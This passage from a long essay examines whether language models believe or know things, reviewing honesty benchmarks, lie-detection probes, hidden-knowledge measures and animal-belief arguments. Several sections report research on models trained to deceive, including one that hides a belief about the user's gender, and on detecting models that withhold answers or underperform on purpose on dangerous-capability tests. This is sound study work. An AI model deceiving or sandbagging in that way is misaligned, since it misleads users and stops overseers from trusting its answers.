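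The debates test whether a belief lasts, which is not one of the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein considered adding a standard of stability over time, but thought it was too early to say what it should require. Stability now looks more important. *Toward a Graded Measure* also found that claims with similar support from a probe can differ in stability, and that these differences are associated with how well the model's behaviour holds up. A single probe reading would not reveal the differences.

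### Can a probe replace the neutral question?

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, even though raters' preferences may have shaped that answer. A good enough probe would avoid this problem by letting a tester compare the model's press statement with its internal state, without trusting anything the model wrote.

At present, though, researchers usually need the neutral answer to train or test the probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which studies probes for detecting lies, uses a typical labelling rule, under which a reply is a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. If a model's usual answers are a poor guide to its beliefs, a probe trained on these labels will learn their errors. A truth probe can use labels based on the facts instead,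 but then the researchers have to assume that the model believes the facts they chose.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better evidence of what models believe. They point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or say so as a kind of reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

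So the researchers trained 13 models of their own, which reason in writing before they answer. One had a hidden belief that the user was a woman, but denied having any information about the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote *contente*, the feminine form. The researchers kept only examples where the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the gender models acted on the belief 60% of the time when built on one underlying model and 78% when built on another.

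The researchers then tested two probes, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told the model to lie, the probes scored 0.85 and 0.81. On models *trained* to lie, they scored 0.52 and 0.65. The probe that scored 0.65 was trained on activations recorded just as the model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?". An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples where the reasoning revealed the belief.

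In the earlier worked example, a model contradicted its elicited belief on 35 of 100 questions. Suppose that those 35 answers were all lies, that the other 65 were honest, and that a probe is equally accurate on both. With a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the probe would catch about 30 of the lies and wrongly flag about 10 of the honest answers. At 0.65, it would catch about 23 lies and wrongly flag about 23 honest answers, so half of the answers it flagged would be honest.

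The test may also have been too easy for the probes. Researchers need some sign of a hidden belief to show that a model has one, so they can only test probes on lies that are detectable in some other way. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and conclude that researchers are far from being able to make highly confident claims about what a model believes, although probes may still be useful as one tool among several. Detection may improve, since lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. But published results can also overstate the probes' accuracy. In an earlier study, a probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in how the study's code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

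A probe therefore cannot yet serve as the measure of belief in an honesty test. Models may still have beliefs that these probes miss, because most of the probes look for a single direction at a single layer, and beliefs might be spread over many layers or stored in a form that no linear probe can read. The probes' failure also doesn't make the neutral question a better measure of belief. A tester can still use both and look more closely at the cases where they disagree. For example, if a model repeats a popular error under neutral questioning but a truth probe classifies the error as false, raters may have taught the model to say something it does not believe. The probe may also be wrong, so the tester would need other evidence, such as whether the model relies on the error when it carries out a task.

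## Whether models can know things in a thinner sense

People say an encyclopedia contains knowledge, though nobody thinks it believes anything. They mean that someone who knew the facts wrote them down and that a reader can learn them by looking them up.

A chatbot doesn't quite fit this description. The blog post *Large Language Epistemology* points out that we trust a textbook because we think its authors knew their subject, but a language model draws on so many sources that it has no particular set of authors to trust. Readers of an encyclopedia also have to find the right entry themselves, whereas a chatbot answers the question they ask, often in words that nobody has used before. Someone who doubts that chatbots have beliefs may still think that they do more than contain knowledge, and want a sense of "know" that fits them.

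### Five definitions and five tests

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) collected five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and asked what each would require of a language model. They noticed that researchers often write that a model knows something without saying which definition they mean. The table applies each definition to the fact that platypuses lay eggs.

| Definition | What it requires | What a tester would check |
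|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it consistently | Whether the model also denies that platypuses bear live young, and accepts that some mammals lay eggs |
| Justified true belief | The model also has a justification | Whether the model can give good reasons, or whether researchers can find some inside it |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The claim is among the things the model knows, and knowing is not built out of believing | Whether the model keeps what it knows apart from what it can merely say |
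| Virtuous belief | The model believes the truth because of good intellectual habits | Whether the answer came from something like weighing sources, rather than from repeating a popular phrase |
| Predictive belief | The true belief helps the model to predict other things correctly | Whether the model gets related questions right, such as what a zookeeper might find in a platypus's burrow |

A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. One that had memorised the sentence "platypuses lay eggs" might reproduce it perfectly but also output "no mammal lays eggs", and so fail the first test. A model might also produce an excellent justification that was unrelated to what caused its answer.

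Four of the definitions include belief, so they don't help someone who thinks models believe nothing. The exception comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a requirement that a model have the claim in a "knowledge bank". That seems too easy to satisfy. In *A State of Mind*, Williamson says that knowing is a mental state, and gives love, hate, pleasure and pain as typical examples. A file of true sentences attached to a chatbot would be a kind of knowledge bank, but, like an encyclopedia, it would not be a mental state.

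Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things. The survey helps readers work out what a researcher probably means by "the model knows". It cannot establish which definition is correct, and whether a particular model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition used.

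### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) propose a kind of knowledge that fits language models, which they call instrumental knowledge. A system has it because of what it can do. A language model has it if it can give good answers to a wide enough range of prompts, and those answers are mostly relevant and close to the truth.

Yildirim and Paul think that to predict text well, a model has to work out what task the text presents. After a long passage, for example, the words "In summary" call for a summary, and a sentence followed by its French equivalent calls for more translation. On their account, instrumental knowledge comes from recognising the task and using it to guide the prediction. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), leaves out this role for the task and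 describes instrumental knowledge as statistical connections that enable useful predictions.

Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, the kind people usually have. A person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can imagine how the objects would move. They say she uses a world model, an internal representation with the same causal structure as the thing it represents. When they asked GPT-4 which was easier, it gave the right answer ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases.

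This example is also a problem for their definition. Their glossary says that a system shows instrumental knowledge of a proposition if it can infer that proposition in response to a prompt and has the wider abilities described above. GPT-4 passed that test for the ball and the box. But anyone who grasped that proposition would be unlikely to get the sphere and the cube wrong, because the rewording barely changes the physics. If instrumental knowledge is knowledge of propositions, the range of prompts should include rewordings like this one. Otherwise, GPT-4 had something closer to knowledge of which sentence to produce.

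Yildirim and Paul think the two kinds of knowledge are partly connected. A model may learn some of the structure of the world because this helps it predict text, as Othello-GPT did with the board. But a detailed world model takes a lot of computation, so they expect training to tend to produce only as much of one as common tasks require. For example, a model can predict which way spilled water will run without being able to trace its path.

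Yildirim and Paul were cautious about how far the Othello result applies to ordinary language. Othello-GPT was trained on more than a million games, and each square on the board had its own token, whereas most things in the world have no such neat code. In one study, the similarities between a model's internal representations of colours correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive. These were small or early models, and Yildirim and Paul predicted that better ones would do better.

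### A garden in Okayama

In 2026, Paul returned to the idea and proposed that a model knows a claim instrumentally if the claim is true, the model has an "instrumental belief" in it, and the model produces it reliably. An instrumental belief has to be thinner than an ordinary belief, since people dispute whether models have ordinary beliefs. Given the earlier paper, the natural reading is that it is whatever state leads the model to produce the claim, and rely on it, when a task calls for it.

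In Paul's example, a tourist asks a chatbot which famous garden she can visit in the Japanese city of Okayama, and it answers Korakuen.

The answer meets the truth condition because Korakuen is in Okayama. If the chatbot had named Kenrokuen, which is in Kanazawa, it would not have known the answer in any sense, however confident it sounded.

To check for an instrumental belief, the tourist could give the chatbot other tasks. If it puts Korakuen on her itinerary for Okayama and suggests seeing the castle across the river on the same afternoon, the same information is guiding several answers. A chatbot that named the garden when asked but then sent her to Kanazawa to see it would not meet the condition.

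Reliability is meant to exclude luck. A chatbot that answers "Korakuen" whenever anyone asks about a Japanese garden would be right about Okayama, but only by luck. A reliable chatbot would give different answers for different cities, and the same answer for Okayama if the tourist phrased her question differently.

### A model that is right 60% of the time

Reliability comes in degrees. If a tester asks a model about the gardens of 100 Japanese cities and it gets 60 right, it is less clear whether the model knows those 60 answers.

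The score alone doesn't show what the model knows. The model might get the 50 best-known gardens right every time and guess at the other 50, getting one in five right, for a score of 60. On Paul's conditions, it would know the 50 and be lucky about the 10 it guessed correctly. Another model might have a 60% chance of getting any question right. It would also score about 60, but it would not be reliable about any of the gardens. If each attempt were independent, it would name Okayama's garden correctly three times in a row only about 22% of the time.

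The tester can distinguish these models by asking each question repeatedly and in different words, but must still decide what counts as the same topic. The first model is 60% reliable about Japanese gardens in general and 100% reliable about famous ones, and its answer about Okayama belongs to both groups. Philosophers have long raised this problem against reliability theories of human knowledge. For models, a tester can at least choose the groups before seeing the results and report each separately, which is better than saying that the model knows 60% of the subject.

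It also matters whether the model can tell which of its answers are good. If the first model said "I don't know" about the obscure gardens, its remaining answers would all be right. But as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, most standard tests give developers a reason to make a model guess.

### Does a new definition answer the question?

Paul's second condition may add nothing to the other two. If an instrumental belief is only a state that produces the right answer, then any system that reliably produces right answers has one, and a pocket calculator would know that seven eights are fifty-six. Requiring the model to rely on the claim across different tasks, as with the itinerary, excludes the calculator. But this moves the definition back towards interpretationism, and someone who accepts that such a state is an instrumental belief may wonder why it isn't simply a belief.

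Yildirim and Paul openly suggest that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge, and that language models may be changing what we take knowledge to involve. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, likewise hold that models lack belief and justification, and ask whether some other form of knowledge suits them. Introducing a new sense of "knowledge" is fine as long as it keeps its own label. Physicists did something similar with "work", and people accept that holding a heavy suitcase still is tiring even though it involves no work in the technical sense.

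Dropping the label "instrumental" can mislead. If the chatbot knows where the garden is in the ordinary sense, we can infer that it believes the garden is there, and that if it tells the tourist otherwise, it is deceiving her or has made a slip. Neither inference follows from the instrumental sense. Goddu and colleagues, who replied that models know nothing, thought that talk of even this limited knowledge would mislead people. Paul's definition is useful for describing what we can rely on a model to get right, but it doesn't establish that models know things as people do or have the beliefs that honesty tests require.

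### Williams's machine

A different way to say that models know things is to argue that the ordinary word "know" already applies to them. Decades before ChatGPT, the philosopher Bernard Williams made such an argument about an imaginary machine in "Deciding to Believe", an essay in *Problems of the Self*.

Williams begins with five features of belief:

1. Beliefs aim at truth, so they can be true or false.
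2. The simplest way to express a belief is to assert it.
3. A person can believe something without saying it, and can say something without believing it.
4. Beliefs can be based on evidence.
5. Beliefs help explain what people do, given what they are trying to achieve.

The machine more or less has the first, second and fourth features. It collects information through sensors, derives some of its internal states from others in something like the way we draw inferences, and prints out statements. It also distinguishes what it puts forward as true from what it supposes for the sake of argument.

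But the machine cannot be insincere. Its output comes directly from its state, and any other output means it has broken down. Williams concludes that its states are not beliefs. He calls them "B-states" and says they fit only a much impoverished notion of belief. For full belief, a system must be able to decide to keep quiet about what it believes or to say something else.

Williams is more willing to attribute knowledge to the machine than belief. Some of its B-states are true, and not by accident, because the machine is in them as a result of how things are. He says these "might be called" knowledge. He thinks saying that the machine knows when the aircraft leaves would be close to many of the ways we use "know" of people, whereas "believe" would be far from its ordinary use. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), summarises him as granting the machine only "proto-knowledge",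 which understates his view. He puts "knowledge" in quotation marks at first, but goes on to say that in one central sense the machine "could certainly know something".

In that sense, a person who knows is a source of reliable information. Williams thinks philosophers have missed this because they imagine an examiner, who already has the answer and is checking whether a candidate knows it or merely believes it. Outside examinations, we more often lack the answer and want to find somebody who has it. If we ask who knows when the plane leaves, we can reasonably say that the machine does.

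Williams also describes a woman having an affair who runs in and tells her lover, "He knows," meaning her husband. It would be absurd for the lover to reply that the husband doesn't really know if he only picked it up from the gossip next door. This is a convincing case against requiring good reasons for knowledge, but the husband certainly believes in the affair, as Williams acknowledges, so it doesn't show that someone can know something without believing it. Williams's argument that the machine knows things rests on the claim that the word "know" would still serve most of its usual purposes if we applied it to the machine.

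A bare model falls short of Williams's machine because it has no sensors and does not distinguish asserting something from merely continuing a text. It completes the sentence about Neil Armstrong and the one about Frodo Baggins in the same way. A dialogue system with a search engine is much more like the machine, because it can look up the departure time and state it, and its answer changes if the time changes.

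When today's models depart from their neutral answers on MASK, what they say depends on what the prompt gives them a reason to say, so the departure is not just a breakdown between an internal state and the output. In this respect, such a model is a better candidate for full belief than Williams's machine was. For full belief, it would still have to decide to speak against what it believes, and MASK does not test whether it does.

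Williams's view also makes it harder to use MASK as Ren and colleagues intended. If he is right, a system that could not be insincere would have no beliefs in the full sense, so a tester has to establish belief and the capacity for insincerity together, rather than belief first.

### Good informants

In 1990, the philosopher Edward Craig developed a similar idea by asking why people need the concept of knowledge. People who live together need true information and cannot find everything out for themselves, so they need a way to pick out others who can tell them. Craig argued that the concept comes from this need. When we say somebody knows whether the river is safe to cross, we are recommending her as an informant.

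A good informant has to be likely to be right, and the person asking has to be able to recognise this. Someone in a village might always be right about the river, but she is little use to a traveller if nobody can tell her apart from the people who guess. The first model in the garden example has the same problem. It is always right about 50 gardens, but unless it signals which 50, the tourist has to treat every answer as 60% likely to be right.

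Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings can show its age. A good informant understands what we want to find out and cooperates with us. An encyclopedia falls short of this because it cannot take questions. A chatbot takes questions and adapts its answers to them, so it does much of what an informant does, whether or not it cooperates in Craig's sense. In October 2026, someone who wanted to find out where NIST's elliptic-curve seeds came from would have done better to ask Claude than to ask the people who remembered the story about the joke.

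None of this proves that a chatbot knows anything, because Craig was explaining why we have the concept of knowledge, not giving conditions for applying it. But it explains why people find it natural to say that a chatbot knows things, and it gives them a fair test: whether we can recognise when the chatbot is likely to be right, and whether it tells us. Williams and Craig seem to provide a better case for thin knowledge than a new definition of belief does, because they start from how "know" already works in ordinary speech.

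### Measuring what a model knows but does not say

In the ordinary sense of the word, people can also know things they fail to say. Someone may be unable to recall an actor's name but pick it out at once from a list. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure something like this in language models. It measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, rather than by whether it gave the right answer once.

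They start with a question and a list of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect. They also need a scoring method, which is any way of using the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge is then

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

If *K* is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5. The full definition also averages *K* over different wordings of the question, but their experiment used only one wording per question.

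The value of *K* depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. One external method takes the probability that the model would write the answer. Another shows the model the answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of "True". Internal methods can also use the model's activations, as does the linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

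One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
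| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

There are two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but it is not more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so *K* is 3/8 when these probabilities rank the answers. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its *K* is 1.

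### How much was hidden

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of similar size (Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone was married to, who made a product, which label released a record, or who wrote a book. For each question, they had each model produce 1,000 answers, and added the correct one if it had not appeared. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

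The probe gave a higher average *K* than any of the external methods for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it beat the best external method by 40%, so if that method gave 0.5, the probe would give 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked whether an answer was correct and could recognise many of the answers it failed to write.

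Some of the knowledge was almost impossible to elicit. For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

This limits how much the probe can improve a model's answers. When the models gave their most likely answer, they were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Users would not get this last gain, because it comes from the probe recognising correct answers that somebody had to supply.

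Ranking an answer first is different from taking it to be true. In the Volvo example, the probe gives its top-ranked answer a score of 0.465 and the other correct answer only 0.080. Since the score is the probe's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, it rates every answer on the list as more likely wrong than right. *K* is still 1, because it depends only on the order. If a person thought that Volvo Buses was the best of several doubtful guesses, most of us would call that a hunch rather than knowledge.

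Some philosophers would count more cases as knowledge. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who says he has never learned any English history, but who gives several correct dates in a quiz and thinks he is guessing. He learned them years before and has forgotten doing so. Radford held that the man knows the dates, although he isn't confident enough to believe them. If Radford is right, low confidence need not rule out knowledge, though the man in his example does produce the correct dates.

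It is also unclear whose knowledge the probe has found. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so any information it uses about who made the B58 must come from the model. But as Freire and colleagues note, a model need not use the information that researchers can decode from it. In the most deeply hidden cases, the model never writes the answer, and only an outsider with a trained classifier can read it. The model is then rather like an encyclopedia, which also contains answers that somebody else has to find. These cases are poor examples of knowledge in Craig's sense, because a good informant has to tell people the answer. Llama's ability to recognise a correct answer when asked is a much better example.

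### Cues and concealed answers

If a model has the answer but cannot recall it, a hint might help, as the first letter of a name sometimes helps a person. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by giving the model only the first token of the correct answer and having it complete the rest. For comparison, the test uses first tokens of wrong answers of the same type, chosen to be about as likely beforehand. The test needs no probe, and the model has to produce the answer itself. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, who found that the most advanced models are limited by recalling facts rather than by storing them.

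A hint is less useful if the model is withholding an answer it has. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a test that police use on suspects. An investigator reads out several possible details of a crime, such as different murder weapons, and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one. Dingeto's version shows a model a question with candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct.

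Across eight models, this method found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Guessing gives 0.25, and the method scored 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not have. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it had. When researchers had removed the information by further training, recognition fell to the level of a question the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help developers tell whether a model is withholding an answer or lacks it, which they need to know when they suspect it of deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

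This is also the distinction Williams drew between insincerity and breakdown. Gemma's failure to name Volvo Buses looks like a breakdown between an internal state and the output, since nothing in the question gave it a reason to hide the answer. A model that hides an answer it could give behaves more like a person who keeps quiet. However, recognition alone does not show that the model decided to hide the answer.

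### Back to TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues thought it hard to decide whether a model that answers "No comment" really "knows" the true answer. Researchers now have several ways to test this. A tester could check whether the model ranks "Nothing in particular happens" above "You will have seven years of bad luck", or whether it completes the true answer when given its first word.

The results of Gekhman and colleagues do not settle what happens on TruthfulQA, where the questions are ones on which a popular falsehood competes with the truth. They asked questions such as who made a particular bus, about which few people have strong false opinions. A model that gets such a question wrong may just have trouble recalling a rare fact.

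Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on TruthfulQA in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used 50 of its questions to calculate the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers. They then treated this difference as a direction and, for each new question, chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along it. This method picked the correct answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

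These results suggest that the models had the truth about broken mirrors even though they were more likely to write the superstition, but there are reasons to doubt this. A direction that Armstrong and colleagues calculated from ordinary science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models they compared, it was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. They think that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. But the TruthfulQA direction might also be picking up something about how the test's true answers are written. Many of them deny that anything remarkable happens, and 50 examples could be enough to learn that pattern. In a separate test of judging single answers as right or wrong, the method's AUROC was only 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the model's own probabilities.

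Armstrong and colleagues' paper also appears under another title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests nearly the opposite conclusion. Until other researchers repeat the TruthfulQA result with controls for answer style, it is weak evidence that models know the truths they fail to state.

The doubt that Lin and colleagues raised is therefore smaller than it was in 2021, but it has not gone away. Researchers can now define precisely, and measure, what it means for a model to know something but not say it, but they have more than one definition, and these can give different results. A model that fails to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts probably does not know it if knowing means being able to produce it under other conditions, as the footnote in *TruthfulQA* suggests, but the same model may know it perfectly if knowing means ranking the answer first.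 A tester who writes that a model "knows" the truth about mirrors should say which of these she measured, and neither would show that the model believes it.

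## Animals, infants and the responsibility of developers

Researchers who measure what a model knows mostly start from its answers. A dog cannot answer questions, but most people would say it knows where its owner keeps the lead, because it runs there when it wants a walk. They would still say so if they learned that the dog cannot justify this belief or reflect on it.

Someone who thinks that models know things can argue that dogs, ants and infants know things they cannot justify or report. Knowledge therefore does not require either ability, and a model's lack of human-like reflection does not show that it knows nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly think we can sometimes say that models believe and want things, as we do with animals, without assuming that their beliefs and desires work exactly as ours do.

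The argument removes one reason for denying that models know or believe things, but it gives no reason to think that they do. It also leaves out that chatbots are good at reporting and justifying their answers, which animals cannot do, and may lack things the dog has, such as a sense of smell and a desire to go for a walk. Someone who credits the dog with knowledge because of these things can accept the whole argument and still say that chatbots know nothing.

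### An ant, a dog and an infant

A desert ant can wander far in search of food and then walk straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves it just before it heads home, it walks in the direction and for about the distance that would have taken it home from its original position, then searches for the nest there. The ant must have some internal record of where home is. This record guides the ant's behavior and can be wrong, but the ant uses it for little except getting home. Most people would say that the ant knows the way, but saying that it believes its nest is to the north sounds strained. Williams noticed a similar difference between "knows" and "believes" when applied to his imaginary machine.

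The dog in a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, which Davidson retells in "Rational Animals", is a better candidate for belief. The dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog does not notice, runs to the oak, and stands on its hind legs scratching at the trunk. It is hard to describe this without saying that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

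*Davidson's Master Argument*, a critique of Davidson's view of animals, describes experiments on infants by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They seem to have expected two toys, though they were more than a year too young to say so.

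The ant can do much less with its information than the dog. A dog that saw the cat in the maple would stop scratching at the oak, and might wait under the maple or go home. By this measure, a capable model is closer to the dog, since it can use the location of a garden to answer a question, plan a day and correct someone's itinerary.

But comparing a model to a dog helps only if we know whether dogs have beliefs, and not everyone thinks that question has a clear answer. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich argues that it is moot. He attributes the problem to our concept of belief, which may not properly apply to animals, rather than to a lack of facts about them. If he is right, showing that a model resembles a dog will not tell us whether the model has beliefs.

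Grzankowski and colleagues describe the same difficulty. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe. A very detailed account of belief treats this discomfort as part of believing, so a system that never felt it might have no beliefs, while on a very loose account even a chess computer has them. We can't say whether a dog or a model has beliefs until we decide how much of human belief is essential.

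### Why Davidson says that dogs believe nothing

Davidson thinks that Malcolm's dog has no beliefs, partly because we can't say what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight. If the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, does it also think the cat went up the oldest tree? A person could tell us, but nothing the dog does seems to settle this.

His main argument has three premises:

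1. A creature that has any thoughts of this kind (hopes, fears, intentions and so on) has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no such thoughts. Language models have language, or at least produce it, so the second premise is the one that matters for them. If Davidson is right, we should ask whether a model has the concept of belief before we ask what it believes.

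The reason for the second premise is that beliefs can be mistaken. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, illustrates this with the hammer orchid, part of which looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. A man who mistook a plant for a woman could later realise that he had been wrong, but the wasp can't, and on Davidson's view this is why we should not say that it had a false belief about the orchid.

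Davidson also thought that a creature gets the idea of a mistake only from others. In the notes' example, two monkeys scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them treats a lion as a gazelle, and the other sees both the lion and the wrong response. Davidson called this triangulation because it involves two creatures and a thing they both respond to. A bare model learns from text alone and never does this. Training on raters' judgements is slightly more like it, because a person who has considered the same question marks the model's response as wrong. However, the rater and the model usually share only a text, rather than an object like the lion.

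How demanding the second premise is depends on what "the concept of belief" means, and *Davidson’s Master Argument* considers several meanings. On the most demanding, a creature must understand that others can have false beliefs and how they might come to have them. Psychologists have a test for this. On an intermediate meaning, the creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others as states that help explain what they do. On the least demanding, it only has to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be.

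### False-belief tests on children

Rakoczy (2022) describes the best-known version. A child watches somebody put an object in a box and leave. While that person is away, someone else moves the object to another box. The experimenter then asks the child where the person will look for it. From about the age of four, children say the first box. Younger children consistently say the second, where the object really is.

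They make the same mistake about themselves. In another test, a child says that an egg carton contains eggs, then finds a pen inside. Children under four tend to claim they thought all along that it contained a pen, and that anyone else would think so too.

The usual reply to Davidson's second premise is that young children have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. On the demanding meaning, these results support that reply. Three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and then look there. *Davidson's Master Argument* presents this as a good reason to reject the premise.

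Davidson could reply that young children understand more than they can show, but this would not rescue his argument. Scott (2021) argues that children fail the traditional tests because the tests make too many other demands on them, not because they cannot represent false beliefs. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that even 15-month-olds understood false beliefs, based on how long the infants looked at what a person did. If infants have the concept of belief before they can talk, the concept does not require language, and the third premise is false.

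The evidence about infants is also weaker than it once seemed. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and two colleagues reported that most two-year-olds in a small study looked ahead to where a mistaken person would reach. In 2021, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues repeated the study with the original films and more than four times as many children (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*). Two of the original researchers took part.

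The children first watched a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes while a woman looked on. Each box was below a window, and after a flash and a sound the woman reached through the window above that box to get the ball. In the test, she turned away and the puppet removed the ball, so she had a false belief about where it was. A child who understood this should have looked at the window above the box where she thought the ball was.

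Of 160 children, 49 passed all the checks for attention and for having predicted the woman's action in the last practice film. Only 22 of those 49 looked to the correct side first, which is no better than guessing. Even in the last practice film, where the woman had no false belief, only 54% of the children who were paying attention predicted her action correctly. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably get children to predict actions, so their result is not evidence that two-year-olds lack the concept either.

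*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two more failures to repeat the 2007 finding, one with two- and three-year-olds and the other with 25-month-olds. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested something easier, whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether somebody knows where an object is or has no idea. The 703 adults distinguished the two cases, but the 521 toddlers did not distinguish them as predicted.

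Other methods still produce positive findings. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judged agents by what they were trying to do, even when a false belief about a toy's location made the action turn out badly. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest as a compromise that young children have a practical understanding that lets them deal with mistaken people, but can think about the mistake itself only once they reach preschool age. Most of this matters less to the argument about Davidson than one might expect, because if children acquire the concept of belief late, three-year-olds have beliefs without it, and if they acquire it early, they have it without language.

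### Surprise

Davidson may have had something less demanding than the false-belief test in mind. He wrote that "surprise requires the concept of belief", since to be surprised is to find that things are not as one thought, and this suggests the least demanding meaning of "concept of belief". But Wynn's infants looked longer when a toy was missing, and monkeys also look longer at events they didn't expect. If that is surprise, creatures without language have the concept of belief, and therefore may have beliefs.

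Davidson could deny that looking longer is surprise in his sense. A creature might react to a mismatch between what it expected and what it sees without thinking that it had been wrong. Language models lend this reply some support, because pretraining works by correcting mismatches between a network's predictions and the actual text. If reacting to a mismatch were enough for surprise, every language model would meet Davidson's condition through pretraining alone, and many simpler programs would meet it too.

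Today's agents do something closer to what he seems to have meant. When an agent runs a program it expects to work and gets an error, it identifies the false assumption and drops it. This is at least as good a sign of grasping that one can be wrong as looking at a toy for a few extra seconds. The agent's comment that it is surprised adds little evidence, because people write such comments when their programs fail, and the agent learned from what people write.

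### Do models understand other people's false beliefs?

Researchers have also given models the demanding test. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children. Critics replied that a model could succeed through shortcuts, such as copying a phrase from the story or following the pattern of the famous versions, which were probably in its training data.

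Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 short passages written for an earlier study. In a typical one, John puts a book in a box, and somebody moves it to a basket, either while John is there or while he is away. The passage ends "John believes the book is in the", and they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket", then took the logarithm of the first divided by the second. If "box" gets 0.3 and "basket" gets 0.1, the result is ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive result counts as the answer "box", which is right only if John was away. The places mentioned first and last varied across the passages, so a model would gain nothing by always picking the last one mentioned.

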